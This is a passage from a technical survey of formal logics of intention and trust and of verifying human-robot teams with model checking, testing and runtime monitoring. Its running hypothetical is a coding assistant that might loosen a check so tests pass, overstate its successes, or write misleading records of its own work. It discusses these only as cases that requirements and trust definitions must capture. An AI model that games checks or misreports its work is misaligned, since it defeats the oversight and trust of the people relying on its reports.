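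To guarantee real success, Rao and Georgeff also assume that the agent's beliefs are true, which they admit is a difficult condition for real agents to satisfy. They concede that these theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. A later theorem covers a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and does not lose relevant beliefs.

### Intending the filling but not the pain

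A patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. In Bratman's terms, she does not look for ways to make sure that it hurts, and if the filling turns out to be painless, she won't try again. A logic should therefore not infer that she intends something merely because she believes it follows from what she intends. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), in lecture notes on practical reasoning, call this the side-effect or "package deal" problem.

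In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who has the plain goal of getting a filling and believes that fillings hurt also has pain as a goal. She gets a filling in every world she has chosen, and she considers all of these worlds possible, so there is pain in every one of them. The inference from filling to pain can fail only for persistent goals. If she later learns that an anaesthetic will prevent the pain, she can stop expecting pain while still planning to have the filling. The pain was then never a persistent goal, so she never intended it. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief changes at some point. If she always believes that fillings hurt, she is still committed to the pain in this logic.

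Their own logic blocks the inference however firmly the patient believes the filling will hurt. Strong realism requires a goal world inside every belief world, but it also allows other goal worlds, so the modeller can add one in which the filling is painless. Every goal world then contains a filling but not all of them contain pain, so only the filling is a goal. The same method works for intentions. The patient can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

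This solution fits poorly with Rao and Georgeff's description of intention worlds as the ones that the agent has committed herself to trying to realize, because the patient now has an intention world that she considers impossible. It also works only for consequences that depend on the agent's beliefs. If *q* follows from *p* by logic alone, an agent that intends *p* still intends *q*.

The distinction between intended and foreseen effects also matters for how engineers should write requirements. An assistant might free up disk space believing that this will destroy a user's only backup. It doesn't intend to destroy the backup, so it satisfies the requirement "*a* never intends harm". To exclude this case, the requirement must also cover harm that the assistant expects but doesn't intend.

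### Repairs to the definition

Singh (1992) identified three further problems in Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel and colleagues try to fix.

One problem with defining an intention as a persistent goal is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. The agent must believe that a persistent goal is not yet true, but an assistant that has just run the tests believes it has run them, so it cannot intend to run them again. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action for the sake of an outcome, and in their version an intention specifies an expected outcome as well as an action. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice wants a deeper cut the second time, and an assistant might rerun the tests to see whether an unreliable one fails again.

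Singh also objected to a theorem about when persistent goals come true, because it doesn't require the agent to do anything. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent with a persistent goal eventually forms a plan to achieve it, unless the agent first comes to believe the goal is impossible.

The last problem is that an agent's actions count as fulfilling its intention only if it knew every step in advance. It therefore can't switch between two half-planned tasks, as programmers often do. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which is only a commitment to bringing something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that a particular action will now succeed. This lets an agent start with an incomplete plan. Strong intention is still demanding, because an assistant that tries a fix without being sure it will work does not strongly intend to make the tests pass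 with that fix. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that logical omniscience and part of the side-effect problem remain.

### Intentions as entries in a database

The definitions so far put few constraints on when an agent will carry out its intentions. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020), a household robot keeps its commitment to buy food for dinner but puts off the trip until the last moment, is delayed by an open bridge, and finds the shop closed.

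Van Zee and colleagues develop a proposal by Yoav Shoham (2009), in which a planner decides what to do and two databases store the agent's beliefs and intentions. An intention is an action paired with a time. The agent's *strong* beliefs don't depend on its intentions, while its *weak* beliefs also include whatever follows if it carries them out. For example, if an assistant intends to deploy code at four, it weakly believes that the code will be live at five.

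In this logic, an agent that intends an action must weakly believe that the action's effects will follow, but it only has to avoid believing that the preconditions won't hold. The assistant can plan a four o'clock deployment on the assumption that *h* will approve it, and then add a five o'clock announcement to the plan. If it learns that she has refused, it has to drop the deployment, and also the announcement if that depended on the deployment.

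The databases are *coherent* if the agent weakly believes that it can perform all its intended actions together. When a new intention conflicts with existing ones, the agent must accommodate it without revising its strong beliefs, so it may have to drop an older intention. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) gives postulates for such changes, based on the standard "AGM" postulates for revising beliefs. It proves that any method satisfying them amounts to ranking the possible interpretations of the agent's beliefs and using a function to select which intentions to keep.

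The coherence condition guarantees that the intended actions are possible together, but not that anyone would accept what it takes to perform them. Suppose Bobby can't afford both food and cleaning equipment, but intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2. Van Zee and colleagues point out that these intentions may still be coherent if Bobby can rob a bank at time 1. If there is no other way to do both, the databases may entail that he robs the bank. Similarly, an assistant's plan to have the tests passing by noon might be coherent only because the assistant could loosen a check.

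### Tying the relations to a program

In the logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, the modeller can use any belief, goal and intention relations that satisfy the axioms. In an interpreted system, by contrast, the agents' local states determine the knowledge relation.

In La Torre and Parlato's robot example, the modeller writes a small automaton that specifies which worlds the robot considers possible after each sequence of events. If the robot comes back from the refrigerator without a beer, for example, only the two worlds without beer remain possible. A second automaton specifies the robot's desires in the same way. Neither automaton refers to the robot's software, so a model checker would return the same results about what the robot believes and wants even if a programmer rewrote that software completely.

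A *computationally grounded* semantics would fix this with a rule that takes any state the running program can reach and determines what the agent believes, wants and intends there. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, provide such a rule for AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents:

- The agent believes a fact if the fact is in the program's belief base.
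- It intends a goal if the goal appears in a stack of plans that the program is executing or has suspended while it looks for a subplan.
- It desires everything it intends, along with any goals for which it has yet to choose a plan.

Their tools replace each mental operator with a check on these data structures. The result is an ordinary LTL formula that an existing model checker can process. In one example, a cleaning robot brings garbage to a second robot, which burns it. Model checking showed that the first robot could still believe the garbage was there after the second had burned it.

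Grounding intention in this way also removes the side-effect problem, because a program can have "get the filling" in its stack of plans without having "suffer pain" there. Logical omniscience disappears for the same reason. But Bordini and colleagues' agents count as believing a fact is false whenever it is missing from the belief base, so they are never unsure of anything. The operators also apply only to simple facts, which rules out formulas such as B_h B_a p. And the approach needs data structures whose role in the program is clear. A coding assistant built on a language model may keep a to-do list, but the list may not control what the assistant does.

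### BPICTL

*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) takes a different approach to side effects. It introduces BPICTL, which adds belief, preference (P_a) and intention to the branching-time logic CTL. Belief works as before, but preference and intention use a *neighbourhood semantics*, in which the model gives each state a list of sets of states. The agent intends *p* in a state if the set of all states where *p* is true is on that state's list. The list can include the set of states where the patient has a filling without including the set of states where the patient has pain, so this semantics does not by itself imply that a patient who intends the filling also intends the pain.

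Several axioms connect the mental and temporal operators:

- I_a p → P_a p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_a E◇p. An agent that intends *p* prefers *p*, believes that *p* is false now, and believes that it could become true.
- B_a A○p → B_a A○B_a p. An agent that believes *p* will be true at the next step, whatever happens, also believes that it will then believe *p*. A parallel axiom has E in place of A.
- B_a(p ↔ q) ∧ I_a p → I_a q. An agent that intends *p* also intends anything it believes equivalent to *p*.

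Cao proves that the full set of axioms is sound and complete, meaning that the formulas provable from them are exactly those true in all BPICTL models. Cao also proves that a computer can decide whether a formula is provable.

However, the first and last of these axioms together make intention impossible. Suppose the assistant intends *p*. By the first axiom, it believes that *p* is false now. It therefore believes that *p* is currently equivalent to any contradiction, such as *q* ∧ ¬*q*. By the last axiom, it intends the contradiction. By the first axiom again, it believes that the contradiction could become true, which is inconsistent with its other beliefs. So ¬I_a p is a theorem for every *p*, and no agent in any BPICTL model intends anything. Desire, which Cao defines as preferring something that one believes false, is impossible for similar reasons. The completeness proof doesn't reveal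 the problem, because the models exclude intentions just as the axioms do.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to require the agent to believe that *p* and *q* are equivalent now and at all future times, B_a A□(p ↔ q), and to change the matching axiom for preference in the same way. The patient would then not have to intend the pain, since she knows that things other than fillings hurt. But an assistant that intends the tests to pass, and believes a dashboard is green exactly when they do, would still have to intend the green dashboard. The new axioms would also require redoing Cao's proofs.

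The model-checking algorithm would need no change. It works through the parts of a formula from the simplest up and labels each state with the parts that are true there. It handles the temporal operators by searching the transitions, much as in the four-state example. For I_a p, it finds the set of states where *p* is true and labels every state that has exactly this set on its list. The modeller still has to supply the lists, so BPICTL is no better grounded than Rao and Georgeff's logic. It also has no axiom that makes intentions last, so even in the repaired version an agent could intend *p* in one state and drop it in the next for no reason, unless the modeller added a commitment axiom like Rao and Georgeff's.

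## How have teams of people and robots been verified?

Care-O-bot is a commercial robot that helps people at home, with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) checked how it makes decisions in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors. They took the robot's rules from software in use, put a person in the model, and wrote the requirements with belief operators. Their study therefore shows every step of verifying a human-robot team, including those where part of the original requirement gets lost.

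### From household rules to a model

A database of 31 default rules controls the robot's high-level behaviour. Each rule has a condition and a list of actions. For example, under one rule, when the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, turns the light white, and records that the tray is down.

Webster and colleagues rewrote these rules in Brahms, a language for simulating how people and machines work together. A Brahms agent has beliefs and *workframes*, which are rules of the form "when I believe this, do that". The actions in a workframe take time and can change the agent's beliefs. If several workframes apply at once, the one with the highest priority runs.

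Most of the robot's rules became one workframe each, but rules that involve a conversation needed more than one. For example, when someone sits on the sofa with the television on, the robot comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together. The person can use a tablet to tell the robot to stay and watch, return to its charging station, or carry on with what it was doing. One workframe makes the robot ask the question, and others handle the answers.

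The model has four agents (the robot, the house, the person and a clock) and covers one afternoon, from noon to 6 p.m. The person can sit down to watch television, move to the living room, move to the kitchen, or send the robot to either room. Five workframes represent these choices. The one with the highest priority takes effect with a set probability. If it doesn't, the model tries the next one, and if none takes effect, the person does nothing.

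Brahms can simulate such an afternoon but cannot prove anything about all possible afternoons. Webster and colleagues therefore automatically translated the model into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker for LTL. SPIN ignores the probabilities and explores every choice, so it covers afternoons when the person does nothing and afternoons when she keeps sending the robot from room to room.

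### Four properties of an afternoon

In these formulas, *r* is the robot and *h* is the person.

| Requirement | Formula | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot goes to the kitchen when told | □(B_r B_h kitchen-request → ◇B_r in-kitchen) | 652,573 | 10.1 GB | 20.7 s |
| The robot goes to the sofa when told | □(B_r B_h sofa-request → ◇B_r at-sofa) | 652,573 | 10.1 GB | 20.7 s |
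| The robot offers company when someone watches television | □((B_house sofa-occupied ∧ B_house TV-on) → ◇(B_r at-sofa ∧ B_r has-asked)) | 746,497 | 11.6 GB | 30.7 s |
| The robot knows at 5 p.m. that medicine is due | □(B_clock 5pm → ◇B_r medicine-due) | 652,573 | 10.1 GB | 20.3 s |

All four properties held, and Webster and colleagues report no faults in the rules. The checks took less than a minute each on a laptop but used most of its 16 GB of memory. Webster and colleagues expected adding more rules to exhaust the memory, though they thought a better translator could make the models smaller.

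The formulas are weaker than the English requirements behind them. The first requires only that the robot eventually *believes* it is in the kitchen. A Care-O-bot belief can also be wrong in a way the model doesn't represent. The rule has the robot record that its tray is down, so if the motor jammed, the record would be false but a formula about the robot's beliefs would still hold.

The fourth formula leaves out even more of the original requirement, which was that the robot should remind the person to take her medicine at five o'clock. The formula requires only that the robot comes to believe the medicine is due. The proof doesn't establish that the robot says anything, or that the person takes the medicine. Since ◇ has no deadline, the formula would hold even if the robot formed this belief at 5:55.

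The model also assumes a person who always answers the robot's questions. She lives alone and the doorbell never rings, although the rule database includes behaviour for answering the door. SPIN therefore explored over 650,000 states without testing what the robot does when a visitor arrives. Webster and colleagues call their model of the person basic and say a realistic one would be a significant step forward.

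### Astronauts and the meaning of Brahms

The idea of checking Brahms models came from space exploration. The telephone company NYNEX first developed the language to study how its employees worked, and NASA's Ames Research Center took it over in 1998. In *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005) proposed using Brahms to verify teams of astronauts and robots on the Moon and Mars.

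In one of their examples, an astronaut interrupts a robot that has orders to photograph two places and tells it to photograph a third instead. The team would want to verify that the robot stops its current task at once, photographs the right place, returns to its original tasks when told to, and eventually delivers all three pictures. In another scenario, robots relay radio signals for two astronauts on foot, and software warns an astronaut who loses contact.

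Fisher and colleagues proposed a plan for verification but reported no results. They suggested translating Brahms either into AgentSpeak, a BDI language that model checkers could already handle, or directly into a model checker's input language. The plan depends on treating simple human behaviour as agent behaviour. For example, in one of their workframes, a person walks to a chosen diner if their hunger exceeds 20 and they aren't already there. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this approach, which is that people don't follow well-defined communication protocols as software agents do.

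Brahms also had no mathematical definition, so nobody could show that a translation preserved the meaning of a model. *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) supplied the first formal semantics, a set of rules that specify exactly how each construct changes an agent's state. The translator in the Care-O-bot study is based on these rules, and NASA used them to build a second tool that connects Brahms to several model checkers.

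Stocker acknowledges that human behaviour can be unpredictable and irrational, so no model is guaranteed to represent it. He gives the people in a model the actions typical for the scenario, and verifies the team's procedures on the explicit assumption that people act rationally. That assumption may suit trained astronauts, who rehearse their procedures, but it is harder to accept in one of his case studies, in which a robot helps a person with dementia.

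### Checking the agent program itself

The Care-O-bot proofs apply to a model that people wrote by hand from the robot's rules, so a mistake in translating the rules could have hidden a fault. If an agent runs on a BDI program, a model checker can examine that program directly. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool for this called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program and backtracks to try every possible order of events. AJPF adds a toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages and a version of LTL with operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

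*Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, defines AJPF's belief operator as the earlier AgentSpeak tools did, so B_a p means only that *p* is stored in *a*'s belief base. Dennis and colleagues' later definition also counts anything the agent's programming language can derive from what is stored. Both definitions differ a good deal from possible-worlds belief.

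| Question | AJPF | Possible worlds (KD45) |
|---|---|---|
| When does *a* believe *p*? | *p* is stored, or the language derives it | *p* is true in every state *a* considers possible |
| If *a* believes *p* and *p* → *q*, does it believe *q*? | only if the language derives it | always |
| Can *a* believe both *p* and ¬*p*? | yes, unless the program prevents it | no |
| Can a formula describe *a*'s beliefs about *h*'s beliefs? | no | yes |
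| What determines the answer? | the state of the running program | a relation that the modeller supplies |

If the coding assistant from the earlier example were a program of this kind, AJPF could check that it never reports a pass without believing it, □(Say_ah p → B_a p), provided the modeller treated sending the report as an action. The assistant would satisfy this requirement if "tests pass" was in its belief base when it sent the report, even if a bug had put it there. AJPF could not check whether the assistant believes that *h* will be misled, because expressing that requires one belief operator inside another.

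To save time, AJPF normally checks formulas only after an agent completes a reasoning cycle, in which it typically takes in new information, chooses a plan and carries out a step. If the program adds an entry and deletes it within the same cycle, the entry never counts as a belief. Bordini and colleagues warn users to avoid properties that depend on such intermediate changes.

Model checking is slow when it runs the real program, as AJPF does. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to repeat the AgentSpeak experiment with the two garbage robots, in which SPIN had checked a translated version of the program in 65 seconds. AJPF took nine hours. It explored only 23,655 states, compared with SPIN's 333,413, but each step involved executing a large number of Java instructions.

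Most of Dennis and colleagues' examples are auctions and task-sharing schemes with a few software agents. In one auction, a bidder stores the names of agents it trusts as partners, and deletes a name if a joint bid with that agent loses. None of the examples includes a person. AJPF can check a robot's program only against a simplified world also written in Java, so a person in that world would have to be a Java program too. A real person has no belief base that a tool could inspect, so "*h* believes *p*" would describe only the program the modeller wrote to represent her.

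Checking programs in this way finds faults. *CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, checked a program for a drone that samples dust and takes photographs at the same time. The mission sometimes failed, probably because each task could take memory or storage that the other needed. Doing one task after the other solved the problem. This example involves no people either.

### Simulated people who get bored

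Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, used a BDI agent to play the person who works with the robot, while the robot itself runs ordinary control code. The work belonged to the same research project as the Care-O-bot study, and the project's plan from the start was to combine proofs with simulation and real-world tests.

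The person and the robot assemble a table. She asks for a leg, and the robot picks one up and holds it out. When she says she is ready, the robot checks three sensors, which indicate whether she is looking at the leg, whether her hand is near it, and whether she is holding it. The robot should let go only if all three show that she is ready.

Another agent controls the tests by giving the simulated person beliefs, such as that she needs a certain number of legs or that she has become bored. These beliefs trigger plans, which produce a sequence of actions such as "ask for a leg, then look away". The test software then fills in details, such as the exact path of her hand, and runs the robot's real control code in a physics simulator. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had to set only four beliefs to test a complete handover. They found setting beliefs more intuitive than writing temporal formulas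 for a model checker to turn into tests.

They ran 138 tests from the BDI agents and checked four requirements:

- **The robot lets go when the sensors show that the person is ready.** It failed once, by taking too long.
- **It holds on when they show that she is not ready.** It passed every test that checked this.
- **It does not close its hand when she is too close.** The paper reports 12 failures, but its results table also counts all 138 tests as passes, so the exact number is unclear.
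- **It moves slowly enough.** It always did.

The failures of the third requirement exposed a real flaw in the design, which did not track the person's hand while the gripper closed. The Care-O-bot model includes rooms and rules but not hands, so it could not have revealed this kind of fault.

The BDI tests ran much more of the robot's handover code than purely random tests did, and about as much as tests from a model checker. The comparison is less informative on the other measures. Araiza-Illan and colleagues added 30 random tests in which the person never asks for a leg, so these tests could not have checked whether the robot lets go correctly. The BDI tests also rarely covered some situations. For example, the sensors showed the person ready for all four legs in only one of the 138 tests.

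Two follow-up papers extended the method. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016) used reinforcement learning to choose the simulated person's beliefs, which improved coverage and made the tests more varied. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) added a home-care scenario and again found that BDI agents matched model checking on coverage and beat random generation.

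Coverage measures how much of the robot's code a test runs. It doesn't measure how closely the simulated person resembles a real one, though all three papers describe the agents' behaviour as realistic or human-like. The simulated person acts rationally on the beliefs she receives. She can lose interest or look away, but she doesn't learn from one test to the next, and she grabs a leg out of impatience only if somebody has written a plan for it.

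### Four techniques and three obstacles

These studies used two of the four techniques that Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare in their survey. The table shows each technique applied to the requirement that the robot never lets go of a table leg before the person is ready.

| Technique | What the engineer does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | has software generate a controller from the requirement | needs the most computation and the crudest model |
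| Formal verification | checks or proves that a model of an existing controller meets the requirement in every run | covers only what is in the model |
| Runtime monitoring | adds a monitor that can stop the robot or switch it to a safe mode | detects problems only as they occur |
| Testing | runs many simulated or real handovers and measures what they covered | gives no guarantee |

The techniques run from most to least exhaustive. The less exhaustive ones can handle more complex and realistic systems, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that engineers need to combine techniques.

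They also identify three obstacles that arise because people are involved. The first is writing the requirements. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without doing her exercises for her, and the positions of the robot and the patient are not enough to define "too much help". A robot also has to *look* safe, which may require wider margins than being safe. In shared control, the robot may even have to judge how far it can trust the person, who could be tired.

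Human adaptation is another obstacle to verification. People tire over a day and gain or lose abilities over months, and the robot may be adapting to them at the same time. The person and the robot can then push each other into habits that nobody planned. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that driving styles may differ between countries for a similar reason.

The last obstacle is how much people vary. One simple model is sometimes enough, as with cars that suggest a break when the driver's eyes stop moving. Usually, engineers have to decide how far to tailor the model to an individual, and more tailoring makes it more complex.

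Researchers have made some progress since. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which develops formal requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, reviews several later projects. One combined model checking, simulation and physical experiments to verify a handover in a factory. Another modelled people and service robots as hybrid automata, which combine distinct modes of behaviour with continuously changing quantities, and used statistical model checking to estimate from many simulated runs how often a property holds. A third monitored a dressing robot and adjusted its behaviour during the task.

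Verification with the hybrid automata still depends on the assumption that people behave as the model describes. A monitor needs fewer assumptions because it observes the actual session, so it seems the best suited of the three to people who change. Requirements remain a weak point because, according to the same review, published mission templates for mobile robots do not explicitly include the human team member.

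### Turning requests into formulas

An engineer can write a temporal formula directly or use a tool that accepts structured English. Tumova and colleagues note that software can also learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, and that using language models to translate requirements into formulas has recently become popular. With such a translator, the person working with the robot can state the requirement herself.

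Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a system of this kind called LIMP. In one test request, a robot must visit an elevator, then a front desk, then a kitchen table, and must never go to the elevator once it has seen the desk. One possible translation is:

¬desk U (elevator ∧ (¬desk U (desk ∧ (¬elevator U table))))

The formula requires the robot to reach the elevator before the desk and, after reaching the desk, to stay away from the elevator until it gets to the table. It replaces "seen" with "reached" because a literal reading would make the task impossible if the desk is visible on the way to the elevator.

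LIMP first uses a language model to translate the request into a temporal formula with a description of each object, such as the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. Image-recognition models then find every cabinet, fridge and stove in pictures the robot has already taken, and the system keeps only the objects whose positions match the description. Finally, a planner converts the formula into an automaton that tracks progress through the task, and finds a route, treating forbidden areas as obstacles.

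Quartey compared LIMP with two systems on 150 requests. Both systems also use a language model, but not temporal logic. In NLMap-SayCan, the model lists the steps of the task, and in Code-as-Policies, it writes a control program. The table shows how often each system produced a plan that met every condition in the request.

| Type of request | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
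| Simple commands | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Indirect wording ("I like fruits…") | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex ordering | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Ordering and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

Temporal logic helped most where the order of events mattered, and LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan when the robot had to guess what the person would like. All three systems used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so newer models would probably make fewer translation errors.

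The planner's guarantee applies to the translated formula, even if the formula differs from what the person meant. For 24% of the requests with complex ordering, the sequence of steps did not match the person's intention. LIMP therefore describes its interpretation in plain English and lets the person correct it before the robot moves. The figures in the table do not include these corrections.

This safeguard depends on the person reading the description carefully and noticing any errors. LIMP also assumes that nothing in the mapped surroundings moves. The person makes the request, but the planner does not represent her as someone who might walk into the robot's path.

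### When the proof is finished but the people are not

Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that proofs at design time cannot be enough for systems that include people. In the traditional approach, which they call "trust by design", outsiders trust a system because somebody has proved its software correct. They argue that this fails because people make mistakes, break rules and cheat, and devices malfunction, even when the software works exactly as proved.

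Their example is a shop's refund department. Only certain employees may decide claims for each product, nobody may decide their own claim, a claim can change hands at most once, and every claim must eventually receive a decision. Fettke and Reisig had already proved that their model of the department satisfies these rules, but a real employee, Bob, might still approve his own refund.

Fettke and Reisig propose "continuous trust" instead. The department sends outsiders a record of each event as it happens, and they check whether it fits the model. If Bob's name appears as both customer and decider, they can see the violation immediately. This removes the need to assume that people follow the rules, but the records must be accurate. Fettke and Reisig acknowledge that records can be missing or wrong, though they set this aside in their example. Such errors would matter a great deal for the coding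 assistant, which writes many of the records about its own work.

Fettke and Reisig say little about AI beyond the claim that software may emerge that no human controls. LIMP gives a more concrete reason to doubt design-time proofs for systems with learned parts, since its guarantee begins only after a language model has interpreted the request. Such proofs are still useful despite Fettke and Reisig's argument, because an observer can identify which assumptions to monitor if the proof states them explicitly, and needs a model to compare the records with.

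Some requirements are also easier to prove than to monitor. A monitor can report a conflict of interest as soon as it occurs, but it cannot report that a claim will never receive a decision, because the decision might come tomorrow. All four Care-O-bot properties likewise require something to happen eventually. SPIN can verify them because it examines complete runs of the model, including endless ones. A monitor in the house would need a deadline, such as 5:10 for the robot to speak to the person about her medicine.

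## What does a formula say when it says that one agent trusts another?

In one of the verified programs, an auction bidder kept a list of partners it trusted. The list did not record whether the bidder expected them to be able to do their part, willing to do it, or both.

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that trust has to include such expectations. They treat trust as a structure of beliefs and goals, rejecting the purely quantitative view found in economics and game theory, and hold that the truster needs some theory of the trustee's mind. For example, two developers may each give the assistant a 60% chance of repairing a bug but respond differently. One doubts its skill and might give it an easier task, while the other expects it to take a shortcut and might watch it more closely.

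Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, summarize the theory in four conditions. Agent i trusts agent j to do α in order to achieve φ if:

- i has the goal φ;
- i believes that j is capable of doing α;
- i believes that j has the power to achieve φ by doing α;
- i believes that j intends to do α.

The two middle conditions describe *competence trust*, and the last one describes *disposition trust*. In *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust a bet that involves some risk. They also analyse the simpler case of relying on objects and tools.

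### Trust defined from belief and goals

Logicians have formalized trust in two ways. Some define it from other attitudes, and others make it a basic operator. Herzig and colleagues do the former. They use Cohen and Levesque's goal operator and two operators for actions. After(j:α, φ) means that φ is true after every possible way for j to carry out α, and Does(j:α) means that j is about to do α. Their definition is:

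Trust(i, j, α, φ) = Goal_i ◇φ ∧ B_i ¬After(j:α, *false*) ∧ B_i After(j:α, φ) ∧ B_i Goal_j Does(j:α)

The second conjunct expresses j's capability to do α. Since *false* is never true, After(j:α, *false*) holds only if j can't do α. The definition needs this conjunct because After(j:α, φ) is true for every φ when j can't do α.

Suppose a bug makes the tests fail, and *h* wants the assistant to repair it so that the tests pass (*p*). She knows that the assistant is able to repair the bug but is unwilling to, because it prefers to loosen a check.

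| Conjunct | In words | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal_h ◇p | *h* wants the tests to pass eventually | yes |
| B_h ¬After(a:repair, *false*) | *h* believes that the assistant can do the repair | yes |
| B_h After(a:repair, p) | *h* believes that the repair would make the tests pass | yes |
| B_h Goal_a Does(a:repair) | *h* believes that the assistant intends to do the repair | no |

The last conjunct fails because *h* knows about the assistant's preference. If she didn't, she might believe that it intended to do the repair. All four conjuncts would then be true and she would trust it, though wrongly. The definition describes only the truster's state of mind, not whether her trust is warranted.

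What counts as trust under this definition also depends on how the modeller states the goal. Suppose *h*'s goal is that the tests pass, and she expects the assistant to loosen the check. All four conjuncts then hold for the action "loosen", because loosening the check would make the tests pass. By this definition, she trusts the assistant to do something she would object to. If her goal is instead that the program works correctly, the third conjunct fails, because she doesn't believe that loosening a check corrects the program.

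The third conjunct requires *h* to believe that every possible way of doing the repair would succeed, so she doesn't trust an assistant that she thinks will only probably succeed. Herzig and colleagues mention a version in which the action only has to make φ more probable. The conjunct also doesn't require the assistant itself to know that the repair would achieve φ. But a thief, for example, has the power to open a safe only if he knows the combination, and Herzig and colleagues suggest that a better definition would add the trustee's own belief that α achieves φ.

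### Standing trust and trust in several agents

*h* can trust the assistant to repair bugs even on a day when there are none to repair. Herzig and colleagues call this *dispositional* trust, but "standing trust" is harder to confuse with disposition trust. *h* must consider it possible that she will have the goal one day, even if she doesn't have it now. She must also believe that, from now on, the assistant will be capable, effective and willing whenever certain conditions hold. The condition for willingness might be that the assistant believes she wants the repair, or that it believes it is obliged to make it.

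Herzig and colleagues prove that standing trust becomes trust in the original sense when *h* has the goal and believes that all the conditions hold. They note that the definition doesn't guarantee that the conditions can hold together. For example, *h* could have standing trust in an assistant that is able to do repairs only when online and willing to do them only when offline. They describe a stronger version that excludes such cases.

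Their definition of *reputation* is the same, except that it uses a group's beliefs and goals instead of the truster's. A group belief is what the members publicly accept, so *h* may privately doubt an assistant that has a good reputation in her team.

Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues, in *Trust in complex actions*, extend the original definition to sequences of actions by different agents. Suppose *h*'s goal is for customers to have a working version of a program, which the assistant repairs and a second agent then deploys. The original definition requires the goal to be true immediately after the trustee's action, so *h* couldn't trust the assistant to do the repair toward this goal. Bourdon and colleagues require only that the goal eventually becomes true. They prove that *h* trusts the whole sequence if she trusts the first step and believes that, after it, she will trust the second.

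### From a report to a belief

When trust is a basic operator, the logic has to give it a meaning through axioms or a relation of its own. An early example is Liau's logic BIT (2003), named for belief, inform and trust. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, describe the logic and extend it. T_ij φ means that agent i trusts agent j's judgement on whether φ is true, and the central axiom is:

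B_i Say_ji φ ∧ T_ij φ → B_i φ

If *h* believes that the assistant has told her the tests pass, and trusts its judgement on this, then she believes that they pass. The axiom rules out cases where *h* trusts the assistant on *p*, knows that it has reported *p*, and still doubts *p*.

The axiom doesn't require *h* to think the assistant sincere or competent. She might accept its message because testing software wrote the text automatically. Liau's optional axiom of *cautious trust* adds both beliefs:

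T_ij φ → B_i((Say_ji φ → B_j φ) ∧ (B_j φ → φ))

The first part expresses sincerity and the second expresses competence. Leturc and Bonnet study trust in sincerity separately. With this kind of trust, a report of *p* leads *h* to believe only that the assistant believes *p*. The careful *h* who thought the assistant sincere but doubted its records had this kind of trust.

Another optional axiom, *symmetric trust*, is T_ij φ → T_ij ¬φ. It seems natural if trust is about someone's judgement on a yes-or-no question. But it rules out an *h* who believes the assistant when it reports a failure and not when it reports a success, which would be a reasonable attitude because coding agents often overstate their achievements. Symmetric trust also conflicts with one of the logics in *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (2015), in which trusting j concerning φ implies believing that j believes φ. With both axioms,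 an *h* who trusts the assistant concerning *p* would have to believe that it believes both *p* and ¬*p*. Trust in that logic seems closer to accepting a particular statement than to respecting someone's judgement.

In *A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture*, Li, van der Torre and Yu (2026) examine which of these disputed rules make a difference. They show that symmetry can't be combined with weakening, the rule that someone who trusts a source on φ also trusts it on anything that φ implies. Their logics always include trust in tautologies, so by symmetry *h* also trusts the source on contradictions. A contradiction implies everything, so by weakening she trusts the source on everything.

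Liau rejected the rule that trusting a source on φ and on ψ implies trusting it on φ ∧ ψ, because φ and ψ might contradict each other. Li and colleagues study a filter that accepts only what follows from information that is both received and trusted, and prove that adding the rule never changes what the filter accepts. If *h* hears φ ∧ ψ from a source she trusts on each part, she accepts both parts, and therefore the conjunction, even without the rule.

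### Trust as a relation between states

Liau's logic describes a single moment. In *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues discuss TCTL, an earlier logic that adds trust to the branching-time logic CTL. In TCTL, T(i, j, φ) means that agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ.

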